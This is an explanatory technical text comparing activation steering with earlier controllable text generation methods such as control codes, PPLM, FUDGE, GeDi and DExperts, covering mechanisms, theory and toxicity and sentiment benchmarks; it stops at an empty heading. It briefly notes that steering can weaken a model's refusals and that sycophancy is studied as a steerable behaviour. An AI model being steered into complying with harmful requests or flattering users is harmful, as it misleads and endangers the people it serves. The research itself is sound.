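# Activation steering compared with earlier methods of controllable text generation

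## The problem of controlling text and the four standards of comparison

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model produce fluent, relevant text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as positive sentiment, a particular topic or the absence of toxicity. Activation steering does this by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, usually by adding a vector to them. It leaves the model's weights and the user's prompt unchanged. In its present form, the method dates from 2022 and 2023. By then researchers had tried special training, classifiers that guide word choice, and prompts, so the case for steering depends on what it does better than these methods.

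*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the task into meeting the required condition and preserving the quality of the text. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always prints "What a wonderful film!" has perfect control of sentiment, and an unmodified model keeps all its fluency. The survey also separates content control (length, format, required keywords) from attribute control (sentiment, style, topic, safety), and it rates changes to a model's internal states as especially effective for attributes.

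### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three words: "dull" with a logit of 2, "fine" with 1 and "superb" with 0. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Most continuations will therefore call the film dull. Every method of control ultimately works by changing these percentages.

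A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are computed in a transformer, the standard design. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In every layer, an attention block then gathers information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes the result, and both add their output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits.

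Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This matters for steering because a vector that an operator adds halfway up the stack can reach all the later layers and, through them, the logits.

Methods for controlling text generation can intervene in four places. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them: fine-tuning (further training on selected data) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. The fourth place is the logits, where decoding-time control works.

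What a prompt can achieve depends on the model's training. A user can ask an instruction-tuned model for a happy ending, but a base model has learned only to continue text. Given the line "Write a happy ending for this film review", a base model may well produce another writing exercise, because a page containing that line could plausibly continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's large base model, on demonstrations by human labelers, and trained it further with a reward based on the labelers' rankings of its outputs. The architecture stayed the same, but people preferred the fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters (trained numbers) to the base version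 with 175 billion.

### From control codes to steering vectors

The oldest family of methods compared here introduces control during training. CTRL, a 2019 language model, was trained on texts that each began with a control code, such as "Horror" or "Reviews" with a star rating. Users then picked a code to control the model's output. Its designers had to choose the roughly 50 codes before training. Other researchers fine-tuned an existing model for a single attribute.

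Classifier guidance also began in 2019. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) kept the model's weights fixed and used a small classifier, or a list of topic words, to guide the model towards the desired attribute as it generated text. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts soon followed. They adjust the next-token scores with a classifier or a second language model. Instruction tuning then made prompting the obvious method to try first.

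An early precedent for steering is the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value researchers could fix to make a model write with a chosen sentiment. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) reported vectors that made an unmodified GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence almost perfectly. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computed a vector from only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without optimization. Later methods average over many examples, learn the vector by training, or, in feature steering, take it from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

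The families of methods overlap. Dathathri and colleagues' classifier acted on the model's activations, so Turner and colleagues count the method as a precursor of steering, while Liang and colleagues classify it as a decoding method. By October 2026, the field was large enough for *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) to test 23 methods side by side, including prompting and fine-tuning.

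### Four standards and one film review

A language model might be given a review that opens, "The first half hour of this detective film dragged, and I nearly left," and have to continue it so that it turns positive. Turner and colleagues used a similar task, in which models continued reviews from the film site IMDb with the opposite sentiment. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method of training on preferences, also had a model continue the openings of IMDb reviews positively.

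**Control strength** is how well a method produces the attribute. The usual measure is control effectiveness, the share of outputs that a classifier, an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs against a written scale) or a person finds to have the attribute. If the attribute is positive sentiment, "But the second half is superb, and I came out grinning" passes, while "The second half was worse" fails even though it is fluent. A grudging "the ending is all right" is partly positive, but a yes-or-no measure can only count it as a pass or a fail. Yang and colleagues instead have an LLM judge award 0, 1 or 2 points for no, partial or clear expression of the attribute. Control strength is different from steering strength, which is the number that multiplies the steering vector and does not guarantee strong control even when set high.

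**Fluency** is whether the text reads as competent language. The sentence about the superb second half meets this standard too, whereas "but second half superb superb so superb the film" fails, even though a sentiment classifier might rate it as very positive. When Subramani and colleagues pushed the sentence "the taste is excellent!" in the negative direction, strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 changed nothing. At 1.5 the model wrote "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it wrote the fluent "the taste is unpleasant." A strength of 1.5 was already enough to flip a sentence about bland desserts cleanly in the positive direction, so a strength that works for one sentence can garble another.

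Researchers often use perplexity as an imperfect proxy for fluency. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. Dathathri and colleagues used it while noting doubts about its value for open-ended text. They also collected human ratings from 1 to 5 and counted distinct word sequences to check for repetition.

A continuation can satisfy both of these standards and still be useless as a film review: "But the popcorn was the best I have had in years, and the seats were heavenly." This is a **side effect**, a change in something other than the target attribute. Here, the text has lost its relevance. "But once the detective opens the second letter, the film never lets go" avoids this problem because it changes the verdict while still discussing the film. Training data can cause side effects. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which the training texts tend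 to be positive about science and negative about finance, so a model may learn to treat "positive" as partly meaning "about science".

Many side effects don't appear in the review. A steered model may answer factual questions less well, or comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, so these effects need separate tests. Yang and colleagues test knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). This standard is arguably the most important for a safety tool, since an intervention that fixes one behaviour but damages another may leave the system worse than before.

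**Robustness** is how well the effect survives a change of prompt, task, language, training data or model. Testing it requires at least two outputs. Suppose a method turns the English review positive, and an experimenter then supplies the same opening in Spanish with every setting unchanged. The method passes this test if the continuation is "pero el final me conquistó" ("but the ending won me over") and fails if it is another complaint about the pacing. A failure would make the English result weaker evidence of control than it seemed. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this type with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. They also rebuilt the interventions from different training samples of equal size to see how much the effect depended on the examples in each sample.

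### Why the model must match and the curve must be whole

A comparison of two methods is informative only if both run on the same model. Otherwise, the results mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model. A larger or newer model may write more fluent text even without any control, and Turner and colleagues note that more recent models are also less toxic by default. Early papers often could not match models. Dathathri and colleagues ran their method on a model with 345 million parameters and compared it with CTRL, which has 1.6 billion. For toxicity, Turner and colleagues compared steering on OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, to a published figure for FUDGE on the much smaller GPT-2 medium.

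The type of model matters as much as its size. OPT is a base model, and in the same comparison the prompt made its text more toxic instead of less. This is a fair result for OPT but a poor guide to how prompting affects instruction-tuned models.

A fair comparison requires more than using the same model, because most control methods have an adjustable strength. In Dathathri and colleagues' method, a strength of zero restores the original model, and higher settings push the text further towards the desired attribute but may make it less fluent. Each method therefore has a trade-off curve, which plots control effectiveness against a drawback such as lost fluency as the strength varies. If only one point from each curve is compared, the result depends heavily on which points are chosen. The following invented numbers describe two methods on the same model, each continuing the same hundred negative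 film reviews.

| Continuations that turn positive | Dial on method A | Fluent outputs from A | Dial on method B | Fluent outputs from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 97% | 0 | 97% |
| 55% | 1 | 95% | 5 | 89% |
| 70% | 2 | 90% | 10 | 84% |
| 85% | 3 | 58% | 20 | 78% |

With the strength set to zero, both methods leave the same model. Up to 70 percent control, A loses less fluency than B. At 85 percent, A's fluency drops sharply and B does much better. An experimenter who stops at the second row will recommend A, and one who looks only at the last row will recommend B, though both measured correctly. Someone who runs A at strength 2 and B at strength 20 gets more fluency from A and more control from B, so they can't tell which method is better. Setting both strengths to the same number doesn't help, because the two scales are unrelated.

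*Direct Preference Optimization* compared training methods on its film-review task using 22 training runs that varied how cautious each method was. It plotted the sentiment score against the distance between the new model's probabilities and the original's, because a slightly higher score is not necessarily desirable if it comes with much more drift. Steering has the same problem. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), simple mean-difference steering scored marginally higher on control than the paper's own method, but its usefulness on other tasks dropped by 50 to 75 percent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of feature steering, tested only one strength and lists this as a limitation, because a weaker setting might have kept more of the model's accuracy and coherence.

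Each curve can show only one side effect, and there are many. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects with equal weight, which gives one readable plot per model, but they also report that the ranking of methods changes from one side effect to another. For a developer who cares mainly about refusals, the refusal curve is more useful than the average.

Prompting is also hard to compare with steering because its strength can't be adjusted continuously. Each wording of a prompt gives a single point on the plot. Steering is clearly better than that prompt if some setting gives at least as much control with less loss of quality, or more control with the same loss. If steering gives more control only by losing more quality, the choice depends on how much control the user needs and how much loss they can accept.

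## How the methods change the next word, and what theory predicts

Two methods can turn the same share of film reviews positive and still affect the model quite differently. The mechanism matters because it limits what a method can do. Some methods can make a word more likely in one sentence and less likely in the next, while others, at least in their simplest form, shift the word's probability in the same direction everywhere.

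### Control codes and prefixes

CTRL is the easiest method to write down. Let *a* be the attribute and *x* the text, made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Because every training text began with its control code, ordinary next-token training taught the model the probability of a text given its attribute:

p(x | a) = p(x₁ | a) · p(x₂ | x₁, a) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a) · …

At generation time, the code is the first token of the context, and attention carries its influence to every later position. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the high quality of CTRL's output to this match between what the training optimises and what the user wants. The code has no strength setting because it is either present or absent.

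Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, has a similar effect without changing the model's weights. An attention block stores two vectors for each earlier position: a key, which determines how much weight later positions give to it, and a value, which is the content they receive from it. Prefix-tuning adds keys and values for a few extra positions that don't correspond to any words. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to maximize the probability of the training texts that have the attribute. Ostermann and colleagues classify the method as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, although the model uses the trained vectors as activations.

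### Bayes' rule and the unfinished sentence

Bayes' rule offers a way to add an attribute without retraining the language model:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to become probabilities. The first factor is the existing language model. The second is a classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute, and it takes much less compute to train than a language model. The difficulty is that the classifier has to judge unfinished text.

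Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) deals with this by training the classifier on beginnings. Every opening fragment of a positive review counts as a positive example, so the classifier learns to predict how the complete text will turn out. At each step the method multiplies two numbers for each candidate word:

P(word | text so far, a) ∝ P(word | text so far) · P(a | text so far + word)

In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the model continued "The film was" with "dull" 67 percent of the time, "fine" 24 percent and "superb" 9 percent. Suppose the classifier estimates the chance of a positive review as 0.1 after "dull", 0.5 after "fine" and 0.9 after "superb". Multiplying each word's original probability by the classifier's estimate and rescaling gives roughly 25, 45 and 30 percent. The share of "superb" has more than tripled, but "fine" is now the most likely word because the result still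 depends on the language model's original probabilities. FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate, so in practice it scores only a shortlist of likely words.

GeDi avoids the shortlist. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, describe it as using a small language model with control codes to classify every possible next token through Bayes' rule. The small model computes the probability of the text under the wanted code and under the opposite code. If both classes are equally common, then

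P(a | text) = P(text | a) / [P(text | a) + P(text | not a)]

A single run under each code covers the whole vocabulary. GeDi then raises this result to a power, which sets the strength, and multiplies the large model's probabilities by it.

Liu and colleagues' own method, DExperts, drops the classifier altogether. They fine-tune one small model on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the unwanted one (the anti-expert). If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

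softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, this is equivalent to multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. If the expert gives "superb" a probability of 0.06, the anti-expert gives it 0.02 and α is 2, the ratio is 3 and the word's weight grows ninefold. A word to which both small models give the same probability keeps its weight, so features the two models share, such as grammar, have little effect.

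The ratio can also reverse in some contexts. After "I can't see why anyone called it", the word "superb" suggests a negative review and "dull" a positive one. A good expert might give "superb" a probability of 0.02 and a good anti-expert 0.06, which would shrink its weight to a ninth. DExperts can therefore respond to the whole sentence, provided that its small models capture the meaning well enough.

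Liu and colleagues discard the base model's unlikely tokens before they combine the logits, so the expert cannot bring back a word that makes no sense in context, even if it gives that word a high logit. They chose α = 2.0 for toxicity after looking at the trade-off with fluency, and 3.2 for sentiment. In a variant with no expert, the base model takes its place and the logits become (1 + α)z − αz⁻. Because the method needs only the base model's output, they could apply it even to GPT-3, whose interface gave them only the 100 most likely tokens. The method requires running two extra models at every step, and both must share the base model's vocabulary.

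### The decoding method that already changed activations

PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues' method, also starts from p(x | a) ∝ p(x)p(a | x), but it never scores the candidates one by one. It changes the keys and values that the model has stored for the text so far. Call this stored history *H* and the change to it ΔH, which starts at zero. At every new token the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model and use the attribute classifier to compute log p(a | H + ΔH).
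2. Calculate the gradient *g*, the direction in which a small change to ΔH would raise this number fastest.
3. Take a step of size α along it: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g/‖g‖^γ, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and γ controls how much that length counts.
4. Repeat, usually 3 to 10 times in all, then recompute the logits and draw the token.

Dathathri and colleagues change only the history because earlier text can influence later tokens only through it. For a topic, the classifier can simply be the total probability of a list of words.

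Without safeguards, PPLM finds activations that the classifier rates highly but that produce gibberish. To prevent this, it includes a small penalty in the gradient for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original ones. It also samples from a blend of the original distribution p and the modified distribution p̃, proportional to p̃^γ′ · p^(1−γ′), with γ′ between 0.8 and 0.95. Users can also generate several texts, discard repetitive ones and keep the one the classifier scores highest.

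PPLM is a precursor of activation steering because it changes the stored activations. The two methods differ in how they obtain the direction of the change. PPLM computes a new direction for each token, using several forward and backward passes, while steering usually computes one direction and reuses it for every text. Since PPLM and prefix-tuning both change activations, it seems wrong to treat results for either as evidence about methods that leave activations alone.

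### Four ways to find a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give the general form of steering as

h′ = h + αv

where *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer, *v* the steering vector and α the steering strength. The methods differ mainly in where *v* comes from.

In Activation Addition (ActAdd), Turner and colleagues compute their "Love" minus "Hate" vector by padding the two prompts to the same number of tokens and running the model on each. They record the residual stream just before layer *l* and subtract the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. Then they run the model on the user's prompt up to layer *l*, add the vector multiplied by a coefficient (typically below 15) at only some positions in the text, and let the remaining layers run as usual. A weakness of this method is that the vector contains every difference between the two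 words, including their spelling, how common they are and the phrases they appear in, as well as their sentiment.

Averaging over many pairs removes some of them. In contrastive activation addition, the vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the *i*-th examples with and without the attribute and N is the number of pairs. Quirks that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel. A difference that runs through the whole dataset does not, however large N becomes, which is how a confusion of "positive" with "about science" can get into a vector.

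The mean difference has a mathematical justification. Adding the difference between the average activations of positive and negative texts to every negative text's activation moves the negative average onto the positive one with the smallest possible average squared change to individual activations. Any uneven shift with the same average would move some activations further than necessary, and squaring penalises this. The result concerns only distances between activations and doesn't cover what the model subsequently writes.

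In feature steering, the sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature activations from *h* and rebuilds *h* from them:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b′

Here *E*, *b* and *b′* are learned in training, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary. Training also keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, which is meant to make each of the others represent something recognisable. To steer, an operator picks a feature and adds αdᵢ to *h*. Some researchers instead fix the feature at a set value *c* by adding (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. The training needs no labelled examples of the attribute, but someone has to find a feature that matches it, and there may not be one.

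The fourth approach uses gradient descent to train the vector *v* so that texts with the attribute become as probable as possible when the model runs with *v* added. ReFT-r1, published in 2025 with the benchmark AxBench, trains a single direction so that its product with an activation detects the concept and adding it makes the model write about the concept. It belongs to a larger family of methods called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), in which the added vector can be a simple function of *h*. These methods lose one of steering's advantages, that it needs no training, but they fit the vector to the text the model should produce.

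### One vector at the last layer is a word list

What a steering vector does to the next word is easiest to work out at the top of the network. Let *W* be the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, and ignore the normalisation step that comes just before it. Then

z′ = W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv = z + αWv

The term αWv does not contain *h*, so each word gets a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the preceding text. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) draw the same conclusion in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* and call the equivalent method a soft word blacklist.

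Suppose Wv is −1 for "dull", 0 for "fine" and +1 for "superb", and the steering strength is 2. The table compares the effect of this shift on both sentences above with that of DExperts, which again multiplies weights by 9 and by a ninth. All the numbers are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| Text so far | Next word | Unmodified model | Vector at last layer | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
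| "The film was" | dull | 67% | 9% | 7% |
| | fine | 24% | 24% | 22% |
| | superb | 9% | 67% | 72% |
| "I can't see why anyone called it" | dull | 11% | 0% | 83% |
| | fine | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| | superb | 79% | 98% | 8% |

The two methods have nearly the same effect on the first sentence. In the second, the vector makes the review more negative because it makes "superb" more likely where praising the film requires a different word. No value of α fixes this, since a larger value improves the first sentence but worsens the second.

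Han and colleagues prove with a counterexample that a fixed word bias cannot produce every change in a distribution. For example, suppose a model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and the user wants "AB" every time. The first position needs a bias towards A and the second a bias towards B. But a fixed bias that makes A more likely does so in both positions, so the probability of "AB" never rises above the original 25 percent.

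Their method replaces the vector with a matrix *M*, so the final activation becomes h + εMh, where ε is the strength. The shift in the logits is now εWMh, which depends on the context. They also prove that a matrix of this kind can convert any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. But the proof constructs a suitable model along with the matrix, so it does not show that GPT-2 as it stands has such a matrix. Their other theorem is that a change of style is equivalent to a linear change in the output word vectors. No real model exactly meets its assumptions, which are that a hidden Markov model (one that moves at random between a fixed set of hidden states) generates language, that the state vectors satisfy several independence conditions, and that there is no softmax.

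The derivation ignored normalisation, which rescales the final vector according to its size, so the same αv has a smaller effect when *h* is large, and a very long *v* can make the contribution of *h* negligible. The size of the shift therefore varies with context, but normalisation cannot make the vector favour "dull" in one sentence and "superb" in the other.

### Why a middle layer is different

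Operators usually add the vector much earlier, somewhere in the middle of the stack, where the later layers also read it. The logits then change by the same αWv as before, plus the effect of whatever those layers now compute differently:

change in logits = αWv + W · (changes in the later layers' outputs)

The second term depends on the context, and Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how for the feed-forward block. In its simple form the block computes W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and φ is a nonlinear function. A small change Δh at its input changes the output by approximately

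W₂ · diag(φ′(W₁h)) · W₁ · Δh

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slopes depend on *h*, that is, on the text. An identical vector therefore produces a different output in each context.

Suppose, for example, that φ is ReLU and the steering vector raises one unit's input by 2. In a text where the input was 3, the output rises from 3 to 5. In a text where it was −3, the input rises to −1 and the output stays at zero. Tripling the vector's strength raises the input in the second text to 3, and the unit switches on. The formula above predicts no change there at any strength, because the slope at −3 is zero. Adila and colleagues note that their approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the change, and leaving out such terms can hide effects like this one.

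Attention adds another source of variation, because the altered stream also changes the keys and values, and so how much each position draws from earlier ones. A vector added in the middle layers could in principle make "superb" more likely in one sentence and less likely in another, as DExperts can. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that later layers will respond to the vector as they would to a genuinely positive context.

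Turner and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2-XL offer a little evidence. They compared the model's probabilities for each token with and without a "weddings" vector, across 500 documents. The tokens that gained most on average were mainly about weddings. A word list would produce this too, and the two can't be distinguished by an average over contexts. Their test of different layers is more informative. The vector worked at the first layer, worked best when they added it at layer 6, and became less effective after that. If the fixed term αWv accounted for the whole effect, there would be no obvious reason for an early layer to be best. The comparison isn't clean, since they computed a new vector for each layer, but it suggests that the later layers' processing contributes a good deal.

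### When a shift in activations matches a change in weights

Steering is equivalent to fine-tuning when it adds a constant vector after a layer at every position, because this has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, a set of constants that is part of the model's weights. Turner and colleagues therefore describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". Ordinary fine-tuning changes whole matrices, and it is harder to determine how much of its effect a shift in activations can reproduce.

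Adila and colleagues answer it for small changes. They consider the gated feed-forward block that most current models use,

W_d[φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

in which ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. They expand the effect of a small change in *h* and the effect of small changes in the three matrices. The two results match closely: where fine-tuning has a term ΔW · h, steering has W · Δh. One term has no counterpart, the change in W_d multiplied by the block's inner vector. A shift before the block cannot supply it, but a shift after the block can.

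They then argue for intervening slightly later still, after the block's output is added back to the residual stream. In the Llama model they measured, the feed-forward output made up only 40 to 70 percent of the size of the layer's total output, so intervening only there would miss much of what fine-tuning changes, including attention.

The argument requires two conditions that ordinary steering often fails to meet. First, the change must be small. With a coefficient of 10, which is within Turner and colleagues' usual range, ActAdd adds ten times the entire difference between two prompts, which hardly seems small. Second, the shift must vary by token, because the shift that would copy a fine-tuned model perfectly is its hidden state minus the original model's, and this differs for every token. Adila and colleagues so train a small network at each layer to compute the shift from *h*. These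 networks came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. When Adila and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer instead, the average gap widened to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. The theory therefore doesn't show that a mean-difference vector is as good as fine-tuning.

They also prove that fine-tuning and steering are not interchangeable. A feed-forward block adds its result F(x) to its input *x*, giving x + F(x). Fine-tuning the block's output weights can rescale F(x) but leaves *x* unchanged. A linear steering function applied afterwards rescales the sum, so it changes *x* and F(x) in the same way. If a task requires 2x + 3F(x), neither method can generally produce it alone, but the two together can.

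Kunda and colleagues work in the opposite direction and turn weight changes into steering vectors. They begin with LoRA adapters, compact trained updates to the weight matrices, and give each update an adjustable strength *s*. The hidden state then depends on both the prompt *x* and *s*, and near s = 0 it is approximately

h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + J(x) · s

where J(x) measures how quickly the hidden state changes as *s* increases. This already resembles steering, with J(x) as the vector, except that it differs from prompt to prompt. They remove the dependence by averaging J(x) over many prompts.

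Each step introduces an error, and they give an upper limit for both. The first limit grows with the square of the strength, so doubling *s* makes it at least four times as large. The second depends on how much J(x) varies between prompts. Together, the limits match what users of steering find by trial and error, which is that a vector is most reliable at low strength and on prompts similar to those that produced it.

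The loss was considerable in their experiments. They combined adapters for three styles (laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and measured how often a wanted style appeared. It appeared 78 percent of the time with the plain combination of adapters and 43 percent with the vectors derived from it. With their refined version, designed to keep the approximation error small, the figures were 80 and 46 percent. Part of the gap arose because the adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one. The vectors still did better than the other steering methods they tested, the best of which reached 30 percent.

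### Why a direction should stand for a concept

The algebra so far works for any vector, including a random one. The linear representation hypothesis is a separate claim that networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or toxicity, as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are.

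The strong version is false. Language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and the numbers in addition problems as spirals. This is a problem for steering with a single vector, because moving far enough in a straight line takes the activation off the circle. The weak version is supported by many examples, including sentiment and toxicity, but it is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that some features are linear, so finding one that isn't doesn't contradict it.

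Much of the theoretical support for activation steering comes from Park and colleagues (2024). They consider concepts with two values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as "king" and "queen". A concept has a linear representation if the differences between the output vectors of such pairs all point the same way. They connect this to two other properties, that a linear classifier can read the concept from the activations and that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept's value.

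The connection requires a particular way of measuring angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that transforming all the context vectors by an invertible matrix, and applying the compensating transformation to the word vectors, leaves every probability unchanged. The angle between two concepts is therefore arbitrary until someone chooses a coordinate system. Park and colleagues choose one in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Under the corresponding measure, which they call the causal inner product, the direction for reading a concept is the same as the direction for changing it.

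Their definition also requires that moving along one concept's direction leave the probabilities of independent concepts unchanged. Steering from male to female, for instance, should not affect whether the next word is English or French. This condition is important for control because it rules out side effects, but it is only part of the definition, and a vector computed from film reviews may not satisfy it. The observation that independent concepts are at right angles is also weaker support than it first appeared, since Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

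The theory also covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. "King" and "queen" express one such concept, but it is much less clear which pair of tokens would capture "a review that starts badly and ends well". A pair also doesn't isolate one concept, since the same two tokens can differ in several.

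A more serious limitation for steering is that the proofs apply only to the last layer. So does the explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which, according to Lee and colleagues, derives linear structure from softmax and the standard training objective. In experiments, however, classifiers detect concepts most accurately, and steering works best, in the middle layers. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The theory is therefore strongest at the last layer, where a vector amounts to a word list by the derivation above, and researchers have proved little about the layers that people steer in practice.

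Being able to read a concept from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to change it. An accurate linear classifier for sentiment shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. The classifier's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified pieces with 62 to 75 percent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and with 99 percent accuracy when they were "my piece" and "your piece". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has to name the model, layer, feature and data, and specify whether it concerns reading or use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

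*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem showing that, under specific conditions, linear properties of this type hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. Two separately trained models never have identical output distributions, so the theorem does not guarantee that a concept that is linear in one will be linear in the other.

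### From formulas to performance

In tests by Han and colleagues, the limits on what a method can express predicted the results for sentiment control but not for detoxification. In theory, a fixed word bias should do worse than DExperts and FUDGE because it can't adapt to each sentence. But in the detoxification test, the word bias reduced average worst-case toxicity to 0.270, compared with 0.314 for DExperts with models of the same size, although DExperts produced toxic text on slightly fewer prompts. On the harder task of turning negative openings positive, the bias did perform worse, as theory predicts. Perhaps toxicity depends more on particular words than sentiment does, so adapting to each sentence matters less.

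The same caution applies to steering in the middle layers. Its effect can in principle vary with context, but this depends on how later layers process an activation that may never have occurred in training, and no existing theorem describes that processing. The error bounds that Kunda and colleagues derive could help, but they limit the distance between two hidden states, and the effect on the text also depends on the direction of the difference. For example, a small difference in one direction might change a review's verdict when a larger difference in another would have no noticeable effect.

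The theory predicts almost nothing about fluency. PPLM and DExperts both need explicit safeguards to keep the text readable, which their designers set by experiment. The usual steering formula has no such safeguard, only the number α, and the algebra doesn't predict the value of α at which the text starts to become unreadable.

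## What the older methods achieved when classifiers scored them

Theory leaves many questions about these methods unanswered, so the evidence for each one comes from tests. One comparison can involve 250,000 continuations per method, so software does most of the scoring and human raters check only small samples. Researchers use a classifier to detect whether each text has the target attribute, a language model to compute perplexity, and a count of repeated phrases to measure variety.

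### The standard prompts and scores

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual test for toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They gathered sentences from English web pages linked on Reddit and used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to score each one from 0 to 1. Because toxic sentences are rare, they selected 25,000 from each quarter of that range, for a total of 100,000. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.

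The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores each one. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

Both numbers depend on how many continuations the model writes. PPLM needed 14 seconds for each one, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only ten per prompt from it. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability of any method they tried, 0.17, but ten continuations give a model fewer chances to write something toxic than the 25 drawn from plain GPT-2. If every prompt carried the same risk, plain GPT-2's 0.48 would fall to 0.23 with ten continuations. If the risk varied between prompts, the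 figure would be between 0.23 and 0.48. Most of PPLM's advantage could therefore come from the smaller sample. When Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations from every method, using a larger GPT-2 and fewer prompts for PPLM, PPLM scored 0.518 and the unmodified model 0.520.

Liu and colleagues also made the standard prompts for sentiment. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and a public classifier trained on film reviews labelled each continuation positive or negative. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts (12 or 13 positive continuations), 2,500 negative ones (none positive) and 2,500 positive ones (24 or 25 positive). A prompt's label therefore describes how GPT-2 tends to continue it, and the prompt itself may have no obvious tone.

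A third set, the PPLM prompts, consists of the 35 short openings that Dathathri and colleagues used. With so few prompts, a single text classified differently changes the score by almost three percentage points if the model writes one text per prompt.

To measure fluency, Liu and colleagues averaged the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the one they were testing. To measure diversity, they counted the distinct words, word pairs and word triples in the 25 continuations and divided each count by the length of the text. Plain GPT-2 scored 0.58 for single words, while a program that printed "What a wonderful film" 25 times would score 0.04, because only four of its 100 words would be distinct.

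### Turning a negative opening positive

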